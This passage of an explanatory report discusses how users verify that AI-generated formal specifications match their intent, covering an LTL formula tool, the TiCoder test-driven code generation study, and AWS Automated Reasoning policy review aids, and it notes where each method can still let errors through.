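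With a target of 99%, the program got 99.2% of the formulas right in ten rounds of 20 test tasks, and referred 4% of the formulas to the user for help. Without the second model, it referred 36.5%. On unfamiliar tasks, such as greeting visitors or relaying messages, it got only 84.5% right with the same target. It referred only 6% of those formulas to the user, so most of the failures happened without the program consulting the user.

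The guarantee behind these targets assumes a "benign user", who always picks the right answer if it is on the list. No user study tested this assumption. Users choose between symbols for the next position in an unfinished LTL formula, so they have to know LTL. If real users chose wrongly 30% of the time (an invented figure) and each affected formula involved one question, their mistakes on familiar tasks would spoil about 11% of all formulas without the second model. With it, they would spoil about 1%, mainly because users would rarely be asked to choose.

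### Confirming intent through tests

People can also confirm what they want without reading any formal text. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, a tool that lets them do this for Python programs. A model writes several candidate programs and a set of tests. The tool runs every test on every program and first shows the user the test that divides the programs most evenly. The user says whether the expected result is right, wrong or undefined for that input, and the tool drops the programs that are inconsistent with the answer.

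In one example, the user wants a function that recognises sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore. The tool prompts the user to say whether "aa_bb_cc" should count. A user who had only two sequences in mind says no, which removes every program that accepts longer chains. The description didn't settle this point, and the user may not have thought about it.

Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder with 15 programmers. According to Lahiri, who worked on the tool, the programmers judged AI-generated code correctly about twice as often with it as without it (p < 0.001). They also reported less mental effort. In a larger test, asking up to five questions raised the share of correct first suggestions by about 46 percentage points, but a program took the answers from the reference solution, and real users will sometimes answer wrongly.

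The study with programmers is small and concerns ordinary code, but unlike the studies of restatements and explanations, it measured whether people judged correctly. Its results agree with those for PICK, where people did better with traces than with the candidate expressions. However, a test of a Python function is usually quicker to judge than a robot's trajectory, so the benefit may be smaller for robots.

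### A commercial tool for reviewing policies

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells Automated Reasoning checks, which compare an AI system's answers with a company's policy, for example on staff leave or approving payments. A customer uploads the policy document, and the software extracts variables and logical rules from it. The software also produces a "fidelity report", which scores how completely and accurately the rules represent the document and links each rule to the statements it came from. Staff review the rules and the report, then run tests.

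The links make it easier to compare a rule with its source. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026) presents them as a way to review rules against familiar content. They work best if the source is clear, and AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* tells customers to write rules that each state a condition and an outcome. But like the phrase-by-phrase explanations, a link only shows where a rule came from, so a reviewer still has to notice if the rule leaves out an exception.

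AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* describes two kinds of test. Scenarios generated from the policy's definitions check whether the rules are right, and question-and-answer tests check whether the software translates ordinary language into the right logic. The scenarios are closer to the examples that a solver picks, because they can show staff a case that the rules allow but the company doesn't want.

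The software can also write the questions and answers itself from the uploaded document (AWS, *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation*, 2025). This saves work, but a model that misreads a sentence when extracting a rule may misread it the same way when writing the test, and the test will then pass. Since June 2026, customers have also been able to use AWS's automated refinement workflows to improve a policy from their tests, which makes errors in the tests more harmful.

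AWS's *Use Kiro CLI with an Automated Reasoning policy* describes another option, in which staff ask an AI assistant in English how the rules behave and tell it what to change. Because a model is restating the policy, its answers could describe the policy the company wanted rather than the one it has.

AWS appears to have published no figures on how many faulty rules staff find with any of these aids. Its advertised accuracy of up to 99% refers to the checks on AI answers, not to people's review of the policy. A customer could test its reviewers by planting known errors in a policy and counting how many they catch. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) describes a similar experiment with school mathematics. The researchers inserted errors into solutions written by language models, randomly assigned each of 129 students to one of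 four display formats, and had each student review ten solutions. The same design would work for formal policies, with plain restatements, source links and generated scenarios as the formats.
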